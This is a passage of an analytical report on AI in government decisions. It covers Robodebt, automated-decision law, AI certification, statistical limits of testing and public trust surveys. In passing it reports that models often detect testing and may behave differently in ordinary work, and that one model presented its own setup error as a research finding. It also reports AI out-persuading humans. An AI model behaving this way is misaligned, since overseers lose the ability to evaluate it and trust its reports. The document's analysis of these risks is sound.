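From 2015 to 2019 the Australian government compared what welfare recipients had reported earning with their annual income in tax records. Benefits depended on income in each fortnight, but the scheme divided the annual figure evenly across the year, which could not show what someone had earned while claiming. Suppose a student earned A$1,000 a fortnight for half the year, then lost her job and claimed benefits for the other half. The scheme would average her income to A$500 in all 26 fortnights, so she would appear to have hidden A$500 in every fortnight of her claim. If she did not produce old payslips to show what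 she had earned and when, the system could raise a debt without an official examining her case.

The scheme used simple arithmetic. Even a flawless program would have produced unlawful demands, because social security law did not allow the government to establish a debt from averaged income alone. Lawyers in the Department of Social Services had warned of the problem in 2014, before the scheme began. In 2019 the government conceded in a test case that one such debt was invalid.

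When the Federal Court approved a settlement in 2021, Justice Murphy found that the government had wrongly claimed at least A$1.76 billion from about 433,000 people and collected about A$751 million of it. The government repaid the money and added A$112 million in compensation, and in September 2025 it agreed to pay a further A$475 million. A royal commission that reported in 2023 heard from the mothers of two young men who had died by suicide after the government pursued them for debts under the scheme.

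Robodebt is weaker evidence against AI decision-makers than critics sometimes suggest, since people chose the unlawful formula and ignored the warnings about it. It is better evidence that automation can multiply a legal error. An official who misunderstood the law might have harmed a few hundred people before a tribunal corrected her, but the scheme repeated one mistake hundreds of thousands of times. It also moved the burden of proof to people who were often poor and had thrown away their payslips.

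### Limits in the European Union and California

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal effects on them or affects them in a similarly serious way. The right does not apply to decisions that are necessary for a contract, that the person has explicitly agreed to, or that EU or national law authorises with suitable safeguards. Public bodies mostly need the legal authorisation, since someone who depends on a benefit cannot freely refuse consent.

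European data protection authorities say that an agency can't avoid the rule on "solely" automated decisions by having a clerk sign everything. They say the human involvement must be meaningful and come from someone with the competence and authority to change the result. The EU's Court of Justice went further in the 2023 *SCHUFA* case, holding that a German credit agency's score could itself be an automated decision if a lender relied heavily on it in refusing a loan. A system that only gives advice can therefore count in law as the decision-maker if people nearly always follow it. At least in principle, the rule then covers the permit official who signs whatever her software recommends.

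California has a similar rule for private employers. The No Robo Bosses Act prohibits them from relying solely on an automated system to discipline or dismiss a worker (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, *California Leads the Way With New Slate of AI Bills*, 2026). If an employer relies primarily but not solely on the system, a human must corroborate its output, and the worker can ask which of her data the employer used. The governor has signed the act (Hale, *California Governor Gavin Newsom signs 'No Robo Bosses Act'*, 2026). No other American state had such a ban when the bill passed. Oklahoma considered requiring state agencies to have human oversight of high-risk AI decisions (Oklahoma House of Representatives, *Maynard AI Safeguards Pass First Committee*, 2026).

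The EU's AI Act of 2024 classes AI systems that help judges research facts and law, or apply the law to the facts, as high-risk, which brings duties such as documentation and human oversight. The Act's introductory recitals add that AI may support judges but must not replace them, and that a human must make the final decision. Recitals guide interpretation but are not binding by themselves, so this falls short of an outright ban on AI judges, though it is firmer than the European Parliament's non-binding resolution on political decisions.

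### An arbitrator that both sides choose

The legal position is quite different when the parties consent to a machine decision. In November 2025 the American Arbitration Association, a private organisation that runs hearings for people who agree to settle disputes outside court, introduced an AI arbitrator. It began with construction disputes that the parties argue only through documents, and both sides must agree to use it.

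The "AI arbitrator" organises each side's claims and evidence and gives the parties a summary to check. It then analyses the dispute and drafts an award. A human arbitrator reviews the reasoning, can change the draft, and signs the final award. Despite its name, the system is therefore an adviser on the ladder from tool to sole decision-maker. The award binds the parties because they agreed to arbitrate and a human arbitrator issued it.

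The reviewer makes a real decision if she reads the contract and the evidence before looking at the system's draft. If she instead starts from a fluent draft and looks for mistakes, she may miss a document that the system overlooked. American courts rarely correct an arbitrator's errors of fact or law, so the errors she misses will usually stand.

The arrangement is a poor precedent for government even if it works well, because it is optional. Two construction firms that distrust the system can choose a human arbitrator instead, but a resident is bound by her city's planning rules even if she dislikes the software that applies them.

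### One refused benefit claim

Suppose a woman applies for income support, and a computer program refuses her because it counts the savings in an account she shares with her elderly mother. She explained on the form that the money is her mother's, but no official reads the form or the refusal.

| Legal rule | Who made the decision | What she can do |
|---|---|---|
| German social law | The benefits authority | Object, and point out that it ignored her explanation |
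| Australian law with a deeming clause | The department's secretary | Ask for an internal review, then go to a tribunal |
| The *Pintarich* test without a deeming clause | Perhaps nobody | Ask a court to make the agency decide |
| EU data protection law | The authority, or possibly a firm that scored her | Challenge the refusal if no law authorised it, or use the safeguards in the law that did |
| Arbitration by consent, if she were claiming from a private insurer | The human arbitrator who signed | Very little, unless the process was seriously unfair |

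In Germany, a special rule in the Social Code would apply instead of section 35a. It allows full automation when there is no reason for an official to handle the individual case. Her explanation about the account was such a reason, so the refusal is probably unlawful. The refusal is still the authority's act and normally stands until she has it overturned. She has to object in time, usually within a month.

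The Australian deeming clause most clearly identifies whom she can challenge. Legally, the secretary has refused her claim, and a tribunal can look at the bank account and make a new decision. If the program had applied a savings limit that isn't in the statute, she could also argue that the secretary had no power to refuse her on that ground, which is the argument that defeated Robodebt.

Without the clause, the reasoning in *Pintarich* would mean that nobody has decided her claim, so she would have no refusal to appeal, but the agency would still owe her a decision. The Albanian court's statement that a tool cannot replace public powers suggests the same result. This might suit someone with savings and a lawyer, but someone who needs the money for this month's rent would much prefer a bad decision that she can challenge tomorrow.

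None of these rules names the program as the decision-maker. The law gives a machine's output force by attributing it to an authority, an official or an arbitrator. If the output can't be attributed to any of them, there may legally be no decision.

### What a legislature would have to change

A government can usually add an AI adviser to a panel without changing any law. To give an AI system a vote, a legislature would have to make the output count as the machine's own decision rather than somebody else's, which no deeming clause does.

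To give an AI system a seat on a public body, a legislature would first have to change the eligibility rule, which usually requires members to be citizens or registered voters of a certain age. In a state like Tennessee, it would also need an exception to the definition of a person. Many smaller rules also assume a human member, so the legislature would have to say whether the system counts towards a quorum, who declares its conflicts of interest, and whether the seat falls vacant when the supplier withdraws the model. If the body decides individual cases, as a licensing committee does, European law would require safeguards for the people affected whenever the system's vote decided the result.

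How hard it would be to open an office to machines depends on where the eligibility rule comes from. The United Kingdom has no single constitutional document that stands above ordinary legislation, so Parliament could in principle open its own seats to machines by passing an Act. Wyoming's constitution reserves civil offices for qualified electors, so letting a machine serve as mayor of Cheyenne would require a constitutional amendment approved by voters.

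An AI could hold a seat in the US Congress only if the federal constitution were amended. A senator must be at least 30, have been a citizen for nine years and live in the state that elects them. States can neither add to these qualifications nor waive them, so Wyoming could not have made VIC eligible for the Senate.

Germany's limits may be even harder to change. Its Basic Law gives judicial power to judges and makes members of parliament answerable only to their conscience, which is hard to apply to a program. The Federal Constitutional Court also requires an unbroken chain of democratic legitimation from the people to whoever exercises state power, much as Nguyen does. Parliament can amend most of the Basic Law with two-thirds majorities in both chambers, but no amendment may affect its core democratic principles. The court might decide that giving a machine a vote in parliament breaches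 those principles, in which case no majority could allow it without replacing the constitution.

Constitutions can also limit what machines may decide about individuals. In *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970) the US Supreme Court held that a state must offer welfare recipients a hearing before it stops their payments, and that an impartial decision-maker must give reasons based on the evidence. The Court did not need to consider whether the decision-maker must be human. A state that wanted to automate those hearings would probably have to argue in court that a machine can fill the role, and it could not settle the question by passing a statute that calls its software impartial.

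## What certification can and cannot show

A legislature that opened a council seat to machines would still have to choose one. Supporters of certified AI participants want a test to decide which systems qualify and a certificate to record the result. For a committee that decides building permits, the certificate might read like this:

| Part of the certificate | Example |
|---|---|
| Standard | At most 1 wrong verdict in 100, as judged by three experienced building officials |
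| Tester | A laboratory that the province pays and the developer did not choose |
| Version | The model, its instructions, its tools and its document archive, as they stood on 1 March |
| Permitted tasks | Houses of up to three storeys, but no listed buildings |
| Expiry | After 12 months |
| Grounds for withdrawal | An unapproved change to the system, a dangerous approval or a refused audit |

The version entry has to cover more than the model's name. EconoTimes' *GPT-6 Astra Scores 62.7% and 99.9%* (2026) reports that one OpenAI model scored 62.7% on a set of abstract puzzles with the organisers' standard test software and 99.9% on the same set with a different adapter. A council that certified "GPT-6 Astra" would not know which score applied to the system it was getting.

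### The AIWS Trust Rating

*AIWS Trust Architecture for the AI Age*, a March 2026 white paper from the Boston Global Forum, proposes a rating for AI systems in hospitals, banks, government and other settings. AIWS stands for AI World Society, an initiative of the Forum. The Forum did not design the rating to assess AI systems for seats on public bodies, but a legislature could adapt it.

The rating measures a system against eight standards: safety and reliability, transparency, accountability and human oversight, privacy, security, fairness and truthfulness, continuous monitoring, and the reporting of incidents. Assessors give three marks out of ten on each standard. The design mark (D) is for how well the developers built the system to meet the standard, the operation mark (O) is for how it performs in use, and the evidence mark (E) is for independent proof. For safety, these would come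 from the written specification, the failure rate in use and the results of outside tests. The score for each standard is:

S = 0.25D + 0.35O + 0.40E

A weighted average of the eight scores then gives a rating from 0 to 100. Safety counts for 16% and incident reporting for 8%, with the others in between. A system rated 80 or more is "fully trusted", and one rated below 40 may not operate in the scheme's network.

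Giving evidence the largest weight is sensible, since developers tend to judge their own products favourably. But a mark of 6 means "adequate but unverified", so a system marked 6 on everything would score 60 and could operate, subject to conditions, even though no outsider had confirmed anything about it.

Averaging also lets high scores hide a serious weakness. A system that scored 9 on seven standards and 3 on safety would get 80.4 and count as fully trusted. To prevent this, the Forum sets a minimum score of 7 for safety, accountability and fairness in high-risk settings, such as elections and decision support for judges. The white paper elsewhere counts "high-impact public decisions" as high-risk, but the list for this rule omits them, so it is unclear whether the minimum would apply to a council seat.

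Assessors turn failure rates into marks by comparing them with descriptions such as "partial" and "exemplary", so a rating of 85 does not mean that the system is right 85% of the time. A council that wanted to know how many permit decisions the system would get wrong would have to ask for the test results behind the rating.

An assessment takes 16 weeks. The organisation that uses the system first assesses itself. An accredited laboratory then examines the code and logs, a separate auditor checks the evidence, and a panel decides the rating. The certificate lasts 12 months, and a major change to the system or a significant incident triggers a new assessment.

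An organisation that falsifies evidence faces immediate suspension and cannot return for at least 18 months, but one that lets its certificate lapse gets a 30-day grace period and then a yellow flag on a public dashboard. The Forum has no legal power to stop anyone from using a system. A statute for council seats could be stricter and end a system's vote on the day its certificate expired.

### Who would do the testing

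The Forum had not rated any system when it published the white paper. It planned four trials for 2026, in health care, public services, a technology platform and finance, with a report on the method due by the end of the year. It expects to issue the first "Trust Passports", portable certificates for systems with a top rating, in June 2029. A shorter paper, Boston Global Forum's *AIWS Trust Architecture* (2026), calls the rating "proposed" and describes the board that would control the standards as "under formation". Under the white paper's timetable, that board would hold its first meeting three months after the Forum issues the first passports.

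Four trials can show whether the process is workable, but they are too few to validate a rating. One of the Forum's criteria for success is a statistically significant correlation between a system's mark for truthfulness and how often it makes things up. With four systems, the correlation would have to exceed 0.95 to be significant. The Forum also specifies a *positive* correlation, presumably by mistake, since this would mean that systems that made more things up got higher marks.

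The Forum is also campaigning for the scheme it designed. Its chief executive, Nguyen, leads the work, would chair the standards board, and called the architecture "pioneering" at its launch. The white paper concedes that the Forum cannot validate its own method, and it includes some real safeguards. The Forum would have no vote on the board, Nguyen would vote only to break ties, and outside academics could publish critical findings.

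Even so, the MIT Media Lab is one of the candidate laboratories, and an MIT professor on the board leads its work on measuring trust. In a related plan to rate whole countries, the Forum would agree the final score with the government it had just assessed. A council should want assessors to be more independent than this of those they assess.

Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) argues that outside evaluations are of limited use if the evaluators cannot verify that a model is safe and the company is free to ignore them. A legislature could stop the company from ignoring the results by making the AI system's seat depend on them, but that would not make the evaluators any better at verifying safety.

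### What a clean record proves

Testing a system on a few dozen or even a hundred cases gives weaker evidence than people tend to think. In the earlier example of 100 council decisions, the AI system was right in 15 of the 22 cases where it and the council disagreed. If the two were equally accurate, a split at least that uneven would still happen by chance about 13% of the time.

A much better system might make no mistakes in 3,000 test cases. If its true failure rate is p, the chance of a clean run in n independent tests is (1 − p)ⁿ. Statisticians find the upper bound by asking which failure rate would produce a clean run only 5% of the time:

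(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n

For 3,000 tests, the 95% upper bound is therefore about 3/3,000, or 0.1%. The true rate may be much lower, or even zero, but the tests cannot establish that.

| Tests without a failure | 95% upper bound on the failure rate | Expected failures in 500 decisions a year, at that bound |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1% | 5 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 0.5 |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 0.05 |

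A body that takes 500 decisions a year could therefore still expect up to 0.5 failures a year after a perfect test. At 0.5 failures a year, it would have a 39% chance of at least one failure in any year. Whether this is acceptable depends on how serious the failure is. A council could accept wrongly refusing one porch application every two years, but it probably could not accept approving a staircase that later collapses that often.

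The calculation works only if the tests are independent and representative. If a tester produced 3,000 permit applications by changing the names and addresses in 30 originals, the system would tend to pass or fail all 100 versions of an original together. The 3,000 tests would then provide little more evidence than 30, which puts the bound at nearly 10%.

Failures can also come in batches after the test. An average of half a failure a year could mean one bad permit every two years, or 50 years without a bad permit followed by 25 in a week. Australia's Robodebt scheme was closer to the second pattern.

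A developer can also spoil a test by learning from it. One failure in 3,000 cases raises the upper bound on the failure rate to about 0.16%. If the developer fixes that mistake and runs the same cases again, a clean result mostly shows that the system can now handle those cases. The tester would need fresh cases each time, and the certificate should record how many attempts the system took.

### Rare decisions with high stakes

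If one decision in 500 could cause somebody to lose their life or home, a representative sample of 3,000 cases would contain about six such decisions. A perfect record on six cases is compatible with a failure rate of 39%, so the certificate's impressive figure would come almost entirely from the other 2,994 decisions, which mattered much less.

There may not be enough serious cases to test. A town that has ordered 20 flood evacuations can supply only 20 cases, and even a perfect record on them leaves the upper bound on the error rate at 14%. Evacuations in other towns would add cases, but those towns have different rivers and roads. Engineers could simulate thousands of floods, but the simulations would include only the dangers they thought of.

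Serious decisions are also often hard to grade. If a mayor evacuates a district and the river stops just short of it, people may argue for years about whether she was right. Experience after the test would also add evidence slowly. A system that faced one such decision a year would add only one case to its record before a 12-month certificate expired.

The Forum's white paper reserves some of these decisions for people, whatever a system's rating or accuracy. They include criminal sentences, deportations, the use of emergency powers and the removal of a child from a family. AI may supply analysis but may not determine the outcome. The Forum's reasons are mainly about responsibility, but the list also happens to cover many of the decisions for which statistical evidence is weakest.

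### Whether tests resemble the work

Many tests do not resemble the job they are meant to represent. *The Epoch Brief* (Mantell and Stewart, 2026) reports that the research group Epoch AI reviewed eight AI benchmarks, verified one, found three flawed and had too little information to judge the other four. Even good benchmarks mostly consist of well-defined, self-contained tasks. *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* (Brand and Burnham, 2026) therefore concludes that a high score would not mean that AI could take over a whole profession.

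Epoch AI has also tested models on its own staff's work and graded the results by hand. Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that in November 2026 none of six models met the standard Epoch expects of its employees. The six included the two models at the top of Epoch's own index of AI capabilities, so ranking at the top of the index did not mean a model was good enough for the job. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) report in *We tried to automate Epoch* that the best performers in the previous round, in October, were Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, which on average met 65% of the items on Epoch's marking scheme. They count that as failure because a person would still have to find and fix the mistakes.

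Some of the mistakes would be hard to catch. Hong and colleagues describe a pilot experiment in which GPT-6 Astra set the output limit too low for the models it was studying to finish their work. As a result, 22% of the runs returned no answer, and GPT-6 Astra presented this as an important finding about the models. An AI councillor with the same weakness might set up a consultation form that many residents could not open, then report that few residents had objected.

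Epoch's tasks are research, data analysis and graphic design, so the results give little direct evidence about building permits. They support certifying a system for named tasks instead of for general ability. Epoch dropped one chart-drawing task from its tests because Fable 5.1 usually does it acceptably at the first attempt, and Epoch now partly automates that work. *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI* (Mollick, 2026) finds that the newer model is often as good as an expert but well behind people in important parts of many tasks. Mollick adds that the gaps are harder to describe because they no longer come from simple errors. They are presumably also harder to test for.

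New AI models are released so often that one may be superseded before its certification is complete. Epoch published results for Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra in October 2026 and for their successors on 17 November. A 16-week assessment that began with the October results would end in late January, by which time the certified model would be out of date. The council could keep the older version, with its weaknesses, or use the newer one without a certificate.

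Correct answers can go out of date as well. Suppose that a year before an election, an examiner checks a chatbot's answers about how to vote, and officials then change a deadline or move a polling place. If the chatbot gave the same answers in the week of the election, it would mislead voters even though it was still certified.

The UK AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) adds to the evidence that models often suspect they are being tested, so a system that behaves well in an examination may not do so in its ordinary work.

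A city could ease several of these problems by collecting the system's sealed verdicts on real applications before giving it any power. The cases would be current and genuine, and the system would have less reason to think it was being tested.

### A persuasive member

A certificate for accuracy would also miss much of what a member does, because council members try to change each other's minds. *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (Hackenburg et al., 2026) found that AI was more persuasive than debate champions and nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at getting people to give real money.

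That kind of skill could make a council's decisions worse even if the AI member was usually right. If seven councillors judge independently and are each right 70% of the time, their majority will be right about 87% of the time, because their mistakes partly cancel out. If they are joined by an AI member that is right 80% of the time, more often than any of them, but that always persuades all seven, the council will be right only 80% of the time.

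Real councillors are not fully independent, and they may be harder to sway than donors because they know the subject and can hear a colleague argue back. Persuasion can also help, for example when the AI system points out a clause that everyone had missed. A tester would want to know whether the system persuades people more when it is right than when it is wrong.

To measure this, a tester could record councillors' views on a set of past cases, have the AI system argue for an answer the tester knows is wrong in some of them, and then record the councillors' views again. If most councillors who started with the right answer abandoned it, the system should not take part in debates, however accurate its own verdicts were. None of the 24 marks in the AIWS rating covers this. The Forum wants software in its reserved areas to make people enter their own decision instead of confirming the machine's,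 but the AI system may still have persuaded a councillor to make the decision she enters.

### Why ask more of a machine than of a mayor?

Supporters of AI seats can fairly object that nobody gives a candidate for mayor 3,000 test cases, and that many elected officials would do badly on 50. A council that made 20 bad decisions in 100 could hardly justify refusing a seat to an AI system because its failure rate might be as high as 0.1%.

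Certifiers should set the pass mark by comparing the system with the people who do the job now, on the same cases and under the same conditions. Requiring perfection only from the system would protect current officials and harm the residents they serve.

Many human officials face tests. Ontario's building officials, for example, must pass exams on the building code before a council can appoint them. Elected politicians don't have to pass an exam, with good reason, because whoever set it would have power over who could stand for office. For decades, officials in the American South used literacy tests to keep Black citizens from voting, partly by deciding for themselves who had passed.

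People also know more about an untested human than about an untested machine. A woman who has run a school for ten years can probably read a letter of complaint and notice when a colleague is joking. Voters can infer this because human abilities tend to occur together. Such inferences are much riskier with a system that beats experts at one task and fails at a similar one. One model could also hold seats on 200 councils and make the same mistake on all of them, whereas a bad mayor governs only one town.

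The complaint also leaves out the main difference, which is that a mayor holds office because she was eligible under the law and people voted for her, not because she proved that she was competent. If she turns out to be incompetent, she is still the mayor until she is lawfully removed.

### From a certificate to a seat

A good certificate would establish capability by showing how well a particular version of a system did particular tasks under particular conditions. It would also give people some reason to trust the system, though less than a long record of real decisions would. The AIWS label "fully trusted" goes too far, because assessors can at most find that a system deserves trust for certain purposes.

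No score gives a system the right to vote. The Forum's scheme has a similar limit, since even a system rated 100 could not pass a criminal sentence. A council that wanted a certified system as a member would need a law that created the seat, set out who could fill it and made the system's vote count.

The law could make a current certificate one condition of holding the seat, as Ontario does with its examinations. Lawmakers should be wary of giving the seat to whichever system scores highest, because the examiners would then be choosing a member of the council. Under the Forum's rules, 12 of the 17 people on its standards board could approve a change to the rating method. If seats depended on the rating, 12 people whom no voter had elected could change who sat on councils around the world.

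## Whether the public trusts AI systems to govern

Residents might not want an AI system to help govern them even if it passed every test for a council seat. Researchers have asked the public whether AI would make good decisions, whether those decisions would be fair, and whether AI should hold power. Answers differ a lot between these questions, and many people who think AI would make good decisions do not want it to hold power.

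### Chatbots and elected officials

AI does well in comparisons with politicians. The best-known figures come from Global Dialogues, a series of online surveys run by the Collective Intelligence Project. The fourth round, in May 2025, surveyed just over 1,000 people in 68 countries. Tech and Social Cohesion's *More people trust chatbots than elected leaders* reports that 58% trusted their chatbot to act in their best interests and 28% trusted elected officials to do so.

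The Collective Intelligence Project's *How the World Lives with AI* later described the 58% as people who trust chatbots more than their representatives. That doesn't follow, because participants rated the two separately. The share who trusted their chatbot but not elected officials could be anywhere from 30% to 58%.

The comparison is also uneven because people choose a chatbot and can close it, while many of them voted against the politician who represents them. In *Keynote speech by Hon Judith Collins KC at TechLaw.Fest 2026*, Collins (2026), a former minister who heads New Zealand's Law Commission, says that consumers can usually stop using a product, whereas citizens often cannot opt out of government. People may also trust a chatbot with a cover letter without ever having imagined it setting their taxes.

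In the project's 2025 figures, 55% of people trusted chatbots but only about 34% trusted AI companies. Trust in the companies may matter more for a public body, since a council with an AI member would depend on the company that supplied it.

In the same surveys, only 37% or 38% of respondents in 2025 agreed that AI could make better decisions on their behalf than their government representatives. The Collective Intelligence Project's *A global snapshot of trust and AI* nevertheless reports that "the global public" consistently said it could. Agreement rose slightly over three rounds between March and August 2025, but it was 36.6% in the ninth round, so the rise does not seem to have continued.

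All these figures probably overstate the wider public's trust in AI. The Collective Intelligence Project says its ninth round, with 1,103 people in 69 countries, was not nationally representative. It recruited participants online, and 67% were under 35.

### Who wants AI to hold power

In the same ninth round, only 3.7% said they would most like an AI to make community decisions on their behalf. Even if all of them were among those who thought AI could do better than elected representatives, about nine in ten of that group preferred some other arrangement. The most popular choice, at 49.7%, was an AI that helps people understand the issues while they decide for themselves.

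The 3.7% figure overstates people's hostility to AI, because the question asked for their favourite arrangement. Only 8.4% wanted a human to decide for them, so most participants seem to have disliked letting anyone else decide. Even when asked to suppose that AI decided more accurately than humans, 65.8% said it should never decide the rules that everyone lives under, and 70.6% said it should never set a criminal sentence. About a third did not rule out an AI lawmaker. A third also preferred a quick decision by an AI applying existing rules over a longer meeting in person. That task is closer to deciding a building permit than to writing the building code.

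At least 45% of participants in every demographic group agreed that humans should make the decision because humans are affected by it and the AI is not. This reason resembles the argument from reciprocity.

National surveys that ask about AI in parliament find more resistance. In *Democracy by algorithm?*, Pickering, Hansen and Sunahara (2025) analysed answers collected in November 2024 from 990 people in the United Kingdom and 2,117 in Japan. Respondents rated their support for "AI or robots taking decisions for politicians" over the next few years, from 1 ("do not support at all") to 5 ("support completely"). Nearly four in five British respondents chose 1, and the average was 1.40 in Britain and 2.21 in Japan. Support was somewhat higher for AI that helped parliamentarians to take better decisions, averaging 2.12 in Britain and 2.48 in Japan, although almost half of the British respondents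 also chose 1 for this question.

The mention of robots may have put some people off. The question was also about replacing politicians, so the answers are weaker evidence about a single AI member sitting with fifty humans. Pickering and colleagues left out anyone who answered "don't know", which makes opinion look more settled than it was.

Americans seem wary of AI even in much smaller roles. In a survey of Californians by the Carnegie Endowment (2025), 67% of Democrats and 62% of Republicans opposed the federal government using AI in decisions affecting them. Only 16% of men and 8% of women supported government use of AI for personal or community decisions. This wording could cover anything from an AI judge to a program that sorts mail, so opponents may have had quite different uses in mind.

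### Experiments that change who decides

Experiments can show more easily than surveys whether people object to a decision or to whoever made it, because researchers can describe the same decision to everyone and change only the decision-maker. In *With AI through the energy crisis?*, Lünich, Roth and Starke (2026) built on an experiment of this kind that two of them had run in April 2019. In the earlier experiment, 572 members of a German volunteer panel read about how the European Union divides up its annual budget. One group read that politicians decided, another that an AI system decided alone, and a third that the AI system made suggestions for politicians to pass. Each group then rated the process on five-point scales.

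| What people rated | AI alone, compared with politicians alone | AI suggests and politicians decide, compared with politicians alone |
|---|---|---|
| Citizens' chance to take part | 0.49 lower | 0.26 lower |
| Fairness of the process | 0.35 lower | No clear difference |
| Likelihood of reaching its goals | 0.22 lower | No clear difference |
| Acceptance of the decision | 0.35 lower | No clear difference |

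All three groups saw the same chart of where the money went, but people accepted the budget less readily when AI alone had set it. They rated the AI system below politicians on reaching the budget's goals, though the researchers had expected the opposite. An AI adviser lowered only the rating of citizens' chance to take part.

Lünich and colleagues' newer experiment concerned a more local decision, where to put wind turbines. In the summer of 2022, 1,205 Germans read that either an AI system or a citizens' council had proposed the sites. In both versions, a regional authority made the final decision. People rated their chance to influence the decision about 0.23 points lower in the AI version, but their ratings of fairness, expected results and acceptance did not clearly differ between versions. Some participants also read a minister's warning that energy had become a weapon, but this did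 not make them more willing to accept the AI version.

The small gap may have little to do with AI. As Lünich and colleagues point out, few planning decisions involve a citizens' council, so they were comparing the AI system with an unusually democratic alternative. The newer experiment supports the finding that people mostly accept AI advice when a human authority makes the decision. It can't confirm the larger penalty found in 2019, because it had no group in which AI decided alone.

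Other research is mixed. Some studies reviewed by Lünich and colleagues found that people consider automated decisions fairer than human ones, while others found the opposite or no difference. Context probably explains part of this, since people have different worries about a tax calculation than about a job interview. *Artificial Intelligence in deliberation* (Jungherr and Rauchfleisch, 2025) reports an "AI penalty" in public deliberation too, where an AI system may do no more than help with the discussion.

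Both German experiments also predate ChatGPT's release in November 2022. Many people have since started using a chatbot every day, and the Global Dialogues figures suggest that they often like it. A new version of the 2019 experiment might find a smaller penalty for AI that decides alone, or a larger one if people now know more about how chatbots fail.

### Distrust of politicians

People can come to prefer AI to politicians without thinking any better of AI. Suppose a resident rates her council's decisions 5 out of 10 and an AI system's 4. After a bribery scandal, she lowers the council's rating to 3. If a pollster then asks which would decide better, she says the AI system, although her opinion of it has not changed. She may want new councillors and a prosecutor, and would be alarmed if her answer helped put an AI system in charge.

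This is a good reason not to read the 37% as consent. But the evidence from Britain and Japan doesn't suggest that distrust makes people want AI to rule. In Japan, people who trusted the government more were slightly more willing to let AI take decisions for politicians. After Pickering and colleagues allowed for age, education and several other factors, the difference between the lowest and highest levels of trust was about 0.3 of a point on the five-point scale. In Britain they found no clear relationship. Perhaps people who distrust the government expect it to choose a bad system or to use a good one against them.

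The 2019 experiment fits this pattern. People gave EU politicians only 1.90 out of 5 for giving citizens a chance to take part, and still rated AI about half a point lower. In the ninth Global Dialogues round, 48.7% said one of the main things stopping them from having a say in community decisions was that their view would change nothing. Even an honest AI ruler would not obviously solve that problem.

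### If voters chose an AI member

Supporters of AI seats can reply to all these figures that opinion may change. If most people came to want an AI member on a planning committee, they could elect legislators who promised to create the seat. Opponents who base authority on consent would then struggle to argue that nobody had consented. Supporters could accept Pickering's statement in Brunel University of London's *As the UK government expands its use of AI* (2025) that "democracy depends on consent".

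The reply is a good one, but the authority would come from the vote and the law that followed it. If 80% of people in a town trusted a permit system with no legal power, a builder could still ignore its rejection of his plans. If the legislature lawfully gave the system the power to decide permits, he would have to comply or appeal, even if trust had fallen to 10%.

A poll is also a poor substitute for a vote. Respondents spend a few seconds on a question that commits them to nothing. A campaign gives opponents time to explain who would supply the system and what it would cost. Opinion could move in either direction once there is a definite proposal. Collins recalls that the British government planned to make digital identity compulsory for checks on the right to work. Thousands marched against the plan, and the government reportedly backed away from compulsion. On the other hand, Lünich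 and colleagues cite a survey in which only about 15% of Germans favoured using AI in political decisions, yet participants in their own experiment judged a specific AI-assisted process about as fair as one without AI.

Trust still matters to a government that wants such a law. Legislators who ignored public hostility might lose their seats, and officials would struggle to run a system that everyone appealed against. But Collins warns that trust is not a "blank cheque" and that a trusting public may be slower to notice problems. She wants governments to answer six questions about any AI system they use. The first is who authorised it, which an approval rating would not show.

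Even if a large majority voted to let AI systems govern, that might not settle whether the arrangement was legitimate. People who voted against it or were too young to vote would also have to live under it. Their position would be much worse if a later majority could not reverse the decision.

### What a decisive study would measure

Most people accept decisions that go their way, so to find out whether people would accept AI authority, researchers need to study those who lose something because of it. Political scientists call acceptance by the losing side "losers' consent".

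*AI and Collective Decisions* (Fulay, 2026) reports an experiment in which 181 people encountered policy decisions that went against their stated preferences. An AI interviewer had collected people's personal experiences of the issues, and an interactive display showed these alongside the predicted support for each policy. Using the display increased participants' trust, their understanding of other people's views and their sense that the process was legitimate. This is encouraging for AI that helps people understand each other, but the AI system did not make the decisions, so the experiment does not show how people would react if it had.

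A stronger study could use a real benefit, such as a city's grants for home insulation. If the law allowed it, the city would randomly assign applications to an official, to an AI system, or to an official advised by the system. Every applicant would get reasons for the decision, of similar length, and the same right of appeal.

Comparing the people who were refused could mislead researchers. The official and the AI system might turn down different kinds of applicants, and one group might be angrier because it had a better case. The city could avoid this by having all three arrangements assess every application in secret, then comparing only the applicants whom all three would have refused. If 60% of them accepted a refusal from an official and 50% accepted one from the AI system, researchers would need about 390 people in each group to have a good chance of detecting the difference. The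 three groups would total nearly 1,200 refused applicants, more than six times the number of people in Fulay's experiment.

The researchers should ask separately whether the decision was correct, whether the process was fair, and whether the system should have the power to decide. They should also record what people do, including whether they appeal. Appeals are useful evidence but easy to misread, since someone may not appeal because she accepts the refusal or because she can't face filling in another form. The researchers also need to count anyone who withdrew on learning that an AI system might decide, or the study would measure acceptance only among people who had agreed to take part.

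Acceptance may also depend on the system's recent record. The researchers could ask again a year later, after people had heard about some of its mistakes. The city could then hold a binding vote of all residents on whether to keep the system. Some applicants who had accepted their own rejection as fair might still vote to give the job back to an official.

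## Whether people could keep control and take power back

Supporters and opponents of AI seats both say that people should be able to revoke an AI system's role, but they can mean different things by it. A town council has the legal power to revoke if the law lets it end the role, and the technical ability if its staff can cut the system off. It has the practical ability only if officials can promptly take over the work, such as issuing permits. The town needs all three to give the job back to an official. People can lose the practical ability even if no AI system ever holds a seat.

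### Influence that needs no seat

In preliminary survey data from the Inter-Parliamentary Union, an association of national parliaments, 88% of parliaments report using AI (*Implementing AI in parliaments*, 2026). This figure doesn't show how much influence AI has, because it could include parliaments that use AI only to transcribe debates. Officials from 23 parliaments, who met in Rome in May 2026, described much of the use as informal and undeclared, with members and staff bringing their own tools. Because parliaments never authorized this use, they could not easily end it by withdrawing permission.

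In *Detecting undisclosed LLM-generated content in parliamentary texts*, Suvanto, McGlinchey and colleagues (2026) tried to measure undisclosed use. They took 1,400 British and 1,400 Swedish texts from 2014 to 2020, before chatbots were widely available, and used language models to summarise each text and write a new one from the summary. They then trained a program to tell the human paragraphs from the machine ones. On paragraphs not used in training, the program was right 95% of the time in English and 97% in Swedish. They then ran it on texts from 2021 to April 2026.

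| Texts | Flagged as a whole | At least one paragraph flagged |
|---|---|---|
| British written statements, 2021 | 0.1% | 2.4% |
| British written statements, January to April 2026 | 2.1% | 15.5% |
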